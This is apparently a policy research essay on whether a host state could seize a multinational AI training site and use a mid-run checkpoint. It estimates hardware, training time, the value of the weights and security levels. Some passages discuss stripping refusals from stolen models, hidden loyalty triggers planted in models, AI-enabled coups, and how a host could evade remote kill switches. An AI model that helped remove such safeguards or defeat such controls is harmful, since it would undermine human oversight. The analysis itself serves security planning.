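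Zuo and colleagues, most of them at Huawei, ran R1 on a system called CloudMatrix384, which joins 384 of Huawei's Ascend 910 chips with a fast network. The speeds per chip were similar to DeepSeek's:

| Tokens per second per chip | DeepSeek, H800 | Huawei, Ascend 910 |
|---|---|---|
| Processing prompts, without saved results | 4,026 | 6,688 |
| Writing answers | 1,850 | 1,943 |

Huawei measured a controlled test with prompts of about 4,000 tokens, while DeepSeek measured a day of real traffic, so the comparison doesn't prove that the Huawei chip is faster. But a state with enough Ascend chips could clearly have served R1 in 2025. Huawei compressed the model to eight-bit whole numbers, and the compressed model's scores on 16 benchmarks stayed close to those of DeepSeek's own service.

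Huawei's tests also showed that a chip produces fewer tokens in total when each user's answer must come faster. At 20 tokens a second for each user, one chip produced 1,943 tokens a second, enough to write about 97 answers at a time. When Zuo and colleagues required at least 67 tokens a second for each user, the chip's output fell to 538 tokens a second, enough for only eight users. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) later reported 2,400 tokens a second per chip at the slower setting, using 144 chips.

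Knowledge of how to serve models spreads quickly. Nine weeks after DeepSeek's disclosure, LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) described a version of the system built by the developers of SGLang, another open-source serving program. On 12 servers with 96 H100s in total, it generated 22,300 tokens a second per server in a test with 2,000-token prompts. DeepSeek's own servers had averaged 14,800 in daily use. A host whose model used a familiar architecture could start with software like this.

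### DeepSeek V4 on Huawei chips

Within hours of DeepSeek's release of V4 in April 2026, Huawei announced that its whole line of large Ascend systems could run the model, the South China Morning Post reported. Three other Chinese chip companies, Cambricon, Hygon and Moore Threads, also had V4 running on release day, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Ascend, Cambricon and Hygon Completed Day 0 Adaptation to DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Running a model on release day is only a minimal test, though, because the announcements don't include how many users each chip can handle.

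DeepSeek's own figures from 1 December are more informative, covering two hours in which Ascend 950 chips served real users of V4.1 Flash, one of its smaller models. The prompts were long, averaging 98,000 tokens, but the typical user waited only 277 milliseconds for the first token and then received about 138 tokens a second, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

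DeepSeek also compared the Ascend with an unnamed competing chip. 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元*, concludes from DeepSeek's published code that this was probably Nvidia's B200 or GB200. Each Ascend chip earned 118 yuan an hour, and each competing chip earned 318. The Ascend ran at about 26,000 tokens a second and the competitor at about 78,000, according to 大G看科技 (2026), in *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码，单卡每小时收入118元，国产算力大模型全链条跑通*. A state that relied on Huawei would therefore need about three times as many chips to provide the same service.

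Both speeds appear to include only text the chips had to process from scratch. Saved results covered 97.2% of the incoming tokens, so each chip handled about 36 times as much incoming text as it could have without them. AI agents resend their whole history at every step, which probably explains most of this reuse. A state would see a similar benefit if it ran agents, but not if it used its model to read new documents.

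Older Nvidia chips also remain useful. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) describes serving the 1.6-trillion-parameter model on H20s, which lack the newest chips' built-in support for four-bit arithmetic. The main disadvantage of older chips is that they cost more to run. At about 54 tokens a second per user, a million tokens from R1 cost $0.59 on H100s and $0.082 on GB200s, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar*. A government with a few hundred users could easily absorb that difference, even though it could ruin a company with millions of customers.

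### A few copies or a public service

If a state ran 1,000 agents around the clock to look for software flaws, each writing 20 tokens a second, together they would write 1.7 billion tokens a day. DeepSeek's service in February 2025 averaged about 1,070 answer tokens a second per H800 chip, counting the chips that processed prompts. At that rate, the agents would need 19 H800s.

A small service would be less efficient because it could not form such large batches, and a current model may be larger than R1, so several dozen chips is a safer estimate. If the agents had to work at 67 tokens a second, the Ascend figures suggest about 125 chips for writing alone. DeepSeek released its serving software, DeepInfer, in October 2026. The company describes 128 chips as the smallest efficient deployment, with half for prompts and half for answers (Riley, 2026, *DeepSeek open-sources DeepInfer, the inference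 framework behind its production services*).

Serving the public takes far more hardware. Riley reports that one DeepSeek cluster now handles 155 trillion tokens a day, about 200 times as many as the whole service did in February 2025. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend chips at a single site in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). A host would need hardware on this scale only if it wanted to compete with commercial AI companies or collect feedback from millions of users, as Cursor does.

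### How long the rest of training would take

The time needed to finish a run is:

days left = f × C / (n × s × u × 86,400)

Here f is the unfinished fraction of the run and C is the total number of operations in the full run. The host has n chips, each with a top speed of s operations per second, and u is the fraction of that speed that training achieves. There are 86,400 seconds in a day. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and 35% is a reasonably good value for u, so one H100 does 3 × 10¹⁹ operations a day.

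The value of C is harder to choose. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Inkling each took about 10²⁵ operations to pretrain, but the leading closed companies don't publish figures for their models, so the size of their sites has to serve as a rough guide. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts Project Rainier, an Amazon campus in Indiana that Anthropic uses, at the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s at the end of 2025. That campus could do 10²⁷ operations in 66 days, so 10²⁷ is a plausible size for a large closed run.

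For a state with a large AI industry, China is the obvious example. The estimate by Abecassis and colleagues gives it the equivalent of 231,000 H100s in October 2025. For a wealthy host with a foreign-run site, the closest real case is Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and its partners announced in May 2025. They planned a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due to open in 2026. At the ratio of computing power to electricity that Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI, 200 megawatts would support about 180,000 H100 equivalents. The third host has only 2,048 H100s of its own. All three seize a run that is half finished:

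| Host | H100 equivalents | Half of a 10²⁵ run | Half of a 10²⁷ run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large AI industry | 231,000 | 17 hours | 72 days |
| Wealthy, with a large seized site | 180,000 | 22 hours | 92 days |
| Little of either | 2,048 | 81 days | 22 years |

The times in hours are theoretical, because nobody would set up 200,000 chips for less than a day's work. The rest of the table is also optimistic, because it assumes that China could use all its counted chips for one model, although they are at many sites and other users need them. At a utilisation of 15%, which is still realistic, all the times would more than double. Training in eight-bit arithmetic, as DeepSeek did with V3, could shorten these times.

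The national totals are probably far too low. Abecassis and colleagues give 1,079,000 H100 equivalents for the whole US, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million two months later, at the end of 2025. One likely reason is that Abecassis and colleagues count only clusters with public records. The countries' shares may be more reliable. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100 equivalents were in operation worldwide. If the G7 and China had all of them, in the proportions that Abecassis and colleagues found, China would have had about 2.7 million and the G7 members other than the US about 900,000 in total. These figures are somewhat too high, since other countries have chips too, but they suggest that China could finish half of a 10²⁷ run in two or three months with less than a tenth of its chips.

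A host with too few chips might try to rent more. Half of a 10²⁷ FLOP run takes about 400 million GPU-hours on H100s, which would cost $800 million at $2 an hour, and Epoch AI notes that rental prices rose by around 30% in 2026. Supply on this scale exists, since Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100 equivalents. But a government that had just seized its partners' model would have difficulty finding an owner willing to rent to it.

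A project could protect itself by spreading a run over many sites. If the host has a share q of the chips that were doing the training, then:

days left = f × planned length in days / q

Training takes longer on fewer chips, which is why Trinity's 14 remaining days would become 54 on a quarter of the cluster. MacAskill's proposal puts half of the data centres in the US and the rest in eight other countries. If those eight had equal shares, each would have a sixteenth of the total. A host that seized its share halfway through a 90-day run would need 720 days to finish the remaining 45 days of training, and by then the model would be badly out of date.

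The host could still stop early by lowering the learning rate immediately, over the last 10% of a shortened run. This would take only 80 days on a sixteenth of the chips. For the half-finished 10²⁷ run, it would take about ten days on the 200-megawatt site but two and a half years on 2,048 H100s, so it would help a host with few chips only if an ally lent it more.

### Damage to the site

These estimates assume that the seized chips still work. Losing half of them would double the training time. The network is just as vulnerable. In Huawei's CloudMatrix384, as Zuo and colleagues describe it, the switches that join the 48 servers occupy four of the 16 racks. If departing engineers wrecked those racks, all 384 chips would still work but would lose their fast links between servers.

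A slower network also connects the servers, so some training might still be possible. Small-scale serving would be less affected, because each server has its own switches connecting its eight chips. A saboteur who wanted to deny the host a working model would do better to destroy the checkpoint than the hardware, since the host could run a copy on a few servers elsewhere.

### Support and spare parts

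While training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and traced most of them to hardware. If interruptions rose in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 H100s would have one about every half hour. The host would need technicians who could find the faulty part each time.

Losing the manufacturer's support would make this harder but might not stop the run. The host could take parts from broken servers, and would only need to keep most of the site running for a few months. China's experience suggests this is realistic. DeepSeek was serving users on more than 2,000 H800s in February 2025, over a year after the US barred Nvidia from selling that chip to China. New hardware would be riskier, as Arcee found with its B300s.

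### Software for one kind of chip

A checkpoint can move to any chip with enough memory, but the software that trains or serves the model is much less portable. Nvidia's chips use a system called CUDA and Huawei's use one called CANN, and the fastest programs also depend on details of a particular chip generation. According to Riley, DeepInfer runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips and Huawei's Ascend 950 but not on older Nvidia chips.

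If the seized site still worked, the host could use the software already there. Otherwise, engineers would have to adapt the code to other chips. Huawei offers a version of PyTorch, the standard software for building AI models, that lets much existing code for ordinary models run on its chips. Getting a new architecture to run fast is harder. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tests AI chips, found that Nvidia's own serving program did not work well with V4, and SemiAnalysis had to fix part of the code itself. AMD's software also ran V4 poorly for the first few days, and its engineers then spent a month making it much faster. Both companies could study V4's published design, while a host would be adapting a model that no chip company had seen.

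Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, describe how much work DeepSeek put into supporting Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek released Ascend support for six of its basic tools at the end of September, and Shan and Patel expect the company to run mainly on Huawei's systems by 2027 or 2028. They already consider Huawei's software mature. A host that bought Ascend chips now would benefit from all of this, especially if its model resembled DeepSeek's.

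There is less evidence for training than for serving. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reports a claim by the Shenzhen government that a team including Huawei post-trained the whole of V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. Feng notes that Chinese chipmakers have generally struggled with training. *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips* (The Daily Star) reports that Huawei said its chips were used for part of the training of V4-Flash, V4-Pro's smaller sibling. Several sources told 赵 that DeepSeek would train its next large model on the next generation of Ascend chips.

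A host could therefore post-train a seized model on Huawei chips with some confidence. Moving the rest of pretraining to those chips would be riskier. Small differences in arithmetic can destabilize a long run, and the host's engineers might not be able to tell whether a rise in the loss came from the model, the data or the new software.

### Remote disabling

The owners of a site could shut it down remotely only if someone had built in a way to do so. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips had no kill switches and should not have them. A multinational project would probably have to add its own kill switches, as MacAskill proposes.

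How well a switch works depends on what the chips do when the host disconnects the site from the external network. If they run until they receive a signal to stop, the host can disconnect them before the signal arrives. Chips that need regular permission to keep running would shut down once disconnected. This second design is much harder to defeat, but a faulty connection could interrupt everyone's training, which may be one reason for a project to reject it. The host might also eventually find a way around the lock. Nobody has tested such a system against a government with physical access to the chips.

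### Power

The host can't hide how much electricity a site of this size needs. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's data centres use about 1.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, including cooling. The host controls its own grid and can give the site priority, so it can secure power more easily than the foreign companies that built the site. But the site would still depend on a few large power lines and transformers, which take a long time to replace, and a host that imports its fuel could face an embargo.

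Small-scale serving needs little power. Two eight-chip servers would draw about 18 kilowatts, which an ordinary diesel generator can supply. Cutting the site's power could stop the training run, but it would not stop a host from running a usable model it had already copied to servers elsewhere.

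## AI 2027 and the dispute over whether the untuned model is the prize

Worries about stolen models usually concern finished ones, but a seized mid-run checkpoint would be untuned and only partly trained. Analysts disagree about how much such a checkpoint would be worth to a state. The best-known account of a state taking another country's model is fictional. It comes from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen et al., 2025), a forecast written as a month-by-month story.

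### The theft of Agent-2

In the AI 2027 scenario, an American company called OpenBrain has not released its model Agent-2. By January 2027, Agent-2 is almost as good as the best human experts at designing and running AI experiments, and it triples the speed at which OpenBrain improves its training methods. Thousands of copies could also search at the same time for software flaws. China's leading company, DeepCent, is about six months behind.

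China's leaders expect OpenBrain to tighten its security after any theft, so they may get only one chance. They consider taking the earlier Agent-1, but wait and steal Agent-2 in February. The attackers use an insider's login to reach about 25 servers and extract the encryption keys. Each server leaks about 4% of the roughly 3-terabyte checkpoint. The active part of the operation takes less than two hours.

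DeepCent has a capable model but no more chips than before. Its copy immediately starts to fall behind because OpenBrain updates Agent-2's weights every day. By August, DeepCent has tested and deployed the model and given it further post-training. AI 2027 doesn't give a date for when the model first became useful, so six months is an upper limit on how long that took. In August, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain and progressing only half as fast, mainly because it has about 10% of the world's AI computing power and OpenBrain has 20%.

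In AI 2027's scenario, AI speeds up OpenBrain's research on training methods tenfold in June and 25-fold by August. At those rates, the two-month gap would equal between 20 and 50 months of research by people alone.

AI 2027 draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people. It presents its scenario as a best guess and says that progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. The scenario carefully describes what a theft might achieve, but it isn't evidence that a real theft would achieve the same.

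The model stolen in AI 2027 is also further along than a mid-run checkpoint. Agent-2 had finished pretraining, and OpenBrain had already put it through a great deal of reinforcement learning, although AI 2027 describes it as never finishing its training. DeepCent gets something much closer to Composer 2 than to TrueBase, Arcee's mid-run checkpoint. If the story is right, an unreleased model is worth stealing once it can do useful work, and a thief who can choose the moment should wait until then. A host that seized a site halfway through pretraining would be acting early, perhaps because relations with its partners had broken down or because they were about to move the run elsewhere.

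AI 2027 also includes a plan for the US government to seize data centres at home. If America's lead came under threat, the government could take them from OpenBrain's weaker rivals and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%. The government wants the rivals' chips in this plan, and their models hardly matter.

### How well developers protect their weights

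The story's security assumptions rest on a five-level scale from RAND (2024), an American research organisation, which developed it for *Securing AI Model Weights* after interviewing 32 experts. A developer reaches a level when it can keep out the attackers at that level and below. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, the story's supplement on security, summarises them like this:

| Level | Attackers | Budget | Time |
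|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 | Days |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 | Weeks |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Up to $1 million | Months |
| 4 | State agencies on standard operations | Up to $10 million | A year |
| 5 | The most capable states on top-priority operations | Up to $1 billion | Years |

Dean counts a developer as secure at a given level if it has a 95% chance of stopping that level's attackers from stealing its weights within two months. OpenBrain is at level 3 when China steals Agent-2. Dean estimates that moving from level 3 to level 5 would take about 12 months, even as a top government priority.

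Real companies seem to be in much the same position. The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Dean expected leading American companies to reach level 3 during 2026, a forecast that now looks about right or slightly optimistic.

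Anthropic disputes how the reviews have been described, saying that RAND carried them out without access to the company's internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). But in its August risk report, Anthropic described government hackers who use chains of previously unknown flaws as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and added that no frontier developer yet meets the standard of protecting against them.

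Rosen says that better security could slow companies' research, because they would have to isolate their systems from outside networks and let fewer employees see sensitive information. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* quotes Edouard Harris, who co-wrote a 2025 report on data centres, warning that dozens of them might be impossible to retrofit with better security. A multi-country project would therefore need to design its protections before it built anything.

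Even a high security rating would give less protection against a host state. RAND lists a military takeover among 38 ways to steal weights, but most of its analysis assumes a foreign state working in secret. It warns that weights will be much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services use force on their own soil. Limiting the fast internet connections that leave a data centre, which Dean describes as the main difficulty in reaching level 3, would not stop soldiers from carrying out the disks.

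### Why raw weights might be the prize

RAND concentrates on weights because they combine everything expensive about a model: the computing power, the data and the improvements in training methods. It cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use stolen weights, an attacker needs only the model's architecture, which the attacker might be able to work out from the weights, and enough chips to run the model. Running it costs an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. At half a cent, the money spent on training GPT-4 would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens, about as many as K2's largest model was pretrained on.

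This argument is weaker for a half-trained model. A checkpoint from the middle of K2's pretraining would have taken about 44% of the run's compute to produce. Denain and Wu found that the final run is a small part of what a developer spends on research compute. The weights benefit from the experiments behind them but don't record what those experiments found. A host would therefore save a lot of money by seizing a checkpoint late in a run, but much less by seizing one early.

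A state also has uses for a model that it could never sell to the public. The Cipher Brief opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that China could use stolen American models to find software flaws, write malware that is harder to detect and speed up its own AI research. China could also distil them into smaller, cheaper models, which would partly make up for its shortage of chips.

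A raw model could do some of this work, mainly short tasks whose results a program can check. It could also help with weapons research by recalling scientific literature, although a state with a serious weapons programme already employs people who know that literature. The host could also distil it into a smaller model, which would learn to continue text as the raw model does but wouldn't learn to work as an agent, because the raw model can't do that reliably.

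A raw model also has no refusals, but this advantage is limited because a thief can remove them from a finished model. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, expects attackers to do so with ordinary fine-tuning. A host with the choice would do better to take the finished model and spend a little time removing its refusals than to take the raw one and do all of the post-training.

The best argument for preferring an untuned model concerns loyalty. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, who may refuse. AI systems that could do those people's work would remove this check. The paper warns about systems that are openly loyal to one leader, those with secret loyalties, and powerful ones that only a few people can use.

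A multi-country project would have good reason to train its finished model to refuse to help with a coup. Someone at the project could also give the model a hidden loyalty, which a host would find much harder to remove than a refusal. The host can check for refusals by making requests, but a hidden loyalty may appear only in response to a particular trigger. Banerjee suggests that developers use a similar trigger to recognise stolen copies, by training a model to respond to a secret passphrase.

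A leader who wanted an AI system loyal to nobody else would therefore have a reason to prefer a checkpoint from before post-training. Somebody could still have planted a trigger in the pretraining text. Untuned models also follow instructions unreliably, so the host would have to train the model to obey, and the few people in charge of that training could decide whom it obeyed. They might use it against their own government before they used it against another country.

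### Why they might not be

A thief learns little from a model's weights about how to build the next model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), compares weights with algorithmic insights, meaning the methods and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Someone who steals a frontier model's weights can use that model immediately, but a stolen training method can be used in every later model, which may make it more valuable than any single set of weights. In the study's example, a company that had stolen reinforcement learning from human feedback before its publication would have had no new model to use, but it could have improved every language model it trained from then on.

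Insights are also much easier to steal. Dean compares a kilobyte of notes a month with 2 terabytes of weights and puts the difference at about a millionfold, though his figures imply a ratio closer to two billion. Around a thousand people at a leading company know enough to leak something useful. A capable intelligence service may therefore have many of a project's methods before any seizure. Not every state could use them, though. In *AI 2027*, Russian spies regularly steal American methods, but these do Russia little good because it has no major AI project of its own.

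This argument concerns hacking, where the thief may get only the weights. A host that took over a site might also find the training code, the settings and the records of failed attempts. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a training method can exist in code, in documents and in the memories of the people who developed it. A seizure would capture the code and documents. For a state that planned to build its own models, those files could be worth more than the checkpoint.

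Selling the model doesn't look promising either. In a self-described quick overview, Banerjee argues that a state such as Russia could not match OpenAI's prices because it lacks the chips and the scale. If the stolen model was still good enough to attract customers, the original developer could release a better one. Banerjee thinks another government might pay more than $100 million for frontier weights, but doubts they are worth that much when open-weight models are only a few months behind. A buyer of a half-trained checkpoint would also have to pay for the rest of the training.

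The most serious problem is that an unfinished model is weakest at the skills that would make it worth seizing. Advanced hacking and AI research depend heavily on long reasoning and tool use, which Trinity, like the other models, learned mostly after the TrueBase stage. The checkpoint is strongest in general knowledge, which is also what a state can most easily get from a model it downloads.

### How quickly the value fades

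A state that wants a good model can download one. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers that release capable models with open weights. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculates from benchmark scores that on 3 December the best of these models, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

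The gap is wider in some fields. In cybersecurity, an October estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) puts open-weight models 6-7 months behind. The gap also varies by task within cybersecurity. In June, security researchers found that a new Z.ai model could match the latest American models at finding software bugs but was behind them in other work, according to OODA Loop's *China Has Matched Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Resetting AI Race*.

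A seized checkpoint is useful only for as long as the host's version of the model is better than anything it could download. That period is:

months of advantage = months until the owner's release + open-weight lag − months the host needs

Suppose that the owner would have released the finished model three months after the seizure, and that open-weight models match it three months later, at month six. A host that needs four months to finish its version gains two months of advantage. A host that needs seven months gains nothing, because by then it could have downloaded a model as good. Other assumptions give quite different answers:

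| Case | Open models catch up | Host needs 4 months | Host needs 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, with a three-month lag | Month 6 | 2 months | None |
| Cybersecurity, with a lag of six and a half months | Month 9.5 | 5.5 months | 2.5 months |
| General ability, if the owner keeps the model private until month nine | Month 12 | 8 months | 5 months |

These figures assume that the host finishes the model as well as its owner would have. If the host's version were weaker by two months' worth of progress, the two-month advantage in the first row would disappear. The calculation also leaves out paid access to the owner's model. From month three, anyone the owner accepted as a customer could use the finished model, a month before even the faster host was ready. The host would still have reasons to want its own copy, since the owner could monitor its requests or cut it off.

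A checkpoint loses value in another way if the host leaves it unused, for example while looking for chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If C is the compute for a full training run today, then after t months of such progress a new run would need:

C × 2^(−t/8)

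A host that seized K2's largest model halfway through pretraining would need about 56% of the total compute to finish it. By this formula, after just under seven months, a new run would reach the same performance with that much compute. If the host had seized the model four-fifths of the way through, with 30% of the compute left, the checkpoint would keep some of its value for about 14 months. The comparison is rough because the host might not know the newest methods, and because it could use some of them to finish the old run with less compute.

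A stolen model's age matters less for some purposes. Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 study, accepts in an interview that newer models reduce a stolen model's value in economic competition (Rodriguez and Harris, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, 2024). But a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its developer has released a better one. That is a good reason to guard such a model, but it gives a host less reason to seize one, because the host can get the same dangerous ability without a seizure once open-weight models have it.

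### Unreleased models

Raschka's three-month lag applies only to publicly available models, but a seized checkpoint would come from a model that nobody outside the project had used. Developers may keep such models private for a long time. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's American rivals release models in July that come close to what OpenBrain had in January. The third row of the table shows how much difference such a delay could make.

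Keeping a model private might also slow rival developers. If Chinese developers rely on distilling American models as much as US agencies allege, they will find it harder to catch up with a model they can't query. The open-weight lag would then be longer than three months, and the host's advantage would last longer too.

Banerjee sees the most value in unreleased models that speed up AI research, and gives the example of a hypothetical GPT-8 that makes a company's research five times faster. A host with a two-month lead could use such a model to do ten months' worth of research in that time, which might lengthen its lead.

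But computing power also limits progress. In *AI 2027*, better methods account for about half of AI progress and more computing power for the other half, so when AI makes research on methods ten times faster, overall progress is only about five times faster. DeepCent has a tenth of the world's AI chips and a model that speeds up its research, but it still can't keep up with OpenBrain. A host with a few thousand chips would have many ideas that it lacked the computing power to test. And a mid-run checkpoint wouldn't speed up research until the host had finished training it and taught it to work as an agent.

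States may also have unreleased models. In June 2026, former White House AI czar David Sacks put America's lead over China at six to nine months. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) also quotes former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, who thinks it "quite possible" that Chinese developers have very good models in private. A seized checkpoint would give a state with such models a smaller advantage over what it already has than the table suggests.

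### If the project had a monopoly

A half-trained model would be worth the most if a multi-country project, such as the one MacAskill proposes, were the only one allowed to train frontier models. The open-weight lag would hardly matter then, because nobody outside the project could release an open-weight model that caught up. A host that took seven months, or even two years, to finish its checkpoint could still end up with the only frontier model outside the project.

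It would also be harder to finish, because the host could download only older models to help with post-training, and these would fall further behind the model it was trying to train.

The project would continue training if it had a copy of the checkpoint elsewhere. If a host with a sixteenth of the chips seized its site halfway through a 90-day run, the other members could finish the remaining 45 days of training in 48 days. The host would need 80 days even if it cut the training run short. The project would therefore have a better base model at least a month before the host had one at all.

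The other members might act against the host during those 80 days. After the theft in *AI 2027*, the US president orders cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent, and the US and China both move military forces around Taiwan. Months later, the White House asks the Pentagon to plan strikes on Chinese data centres. The cyberattacks do little immediate damage because China has already cut its main site off from outside networks. A host in a joint project would be easier to attack, since its former partners would know where the site was and might have helped build it.
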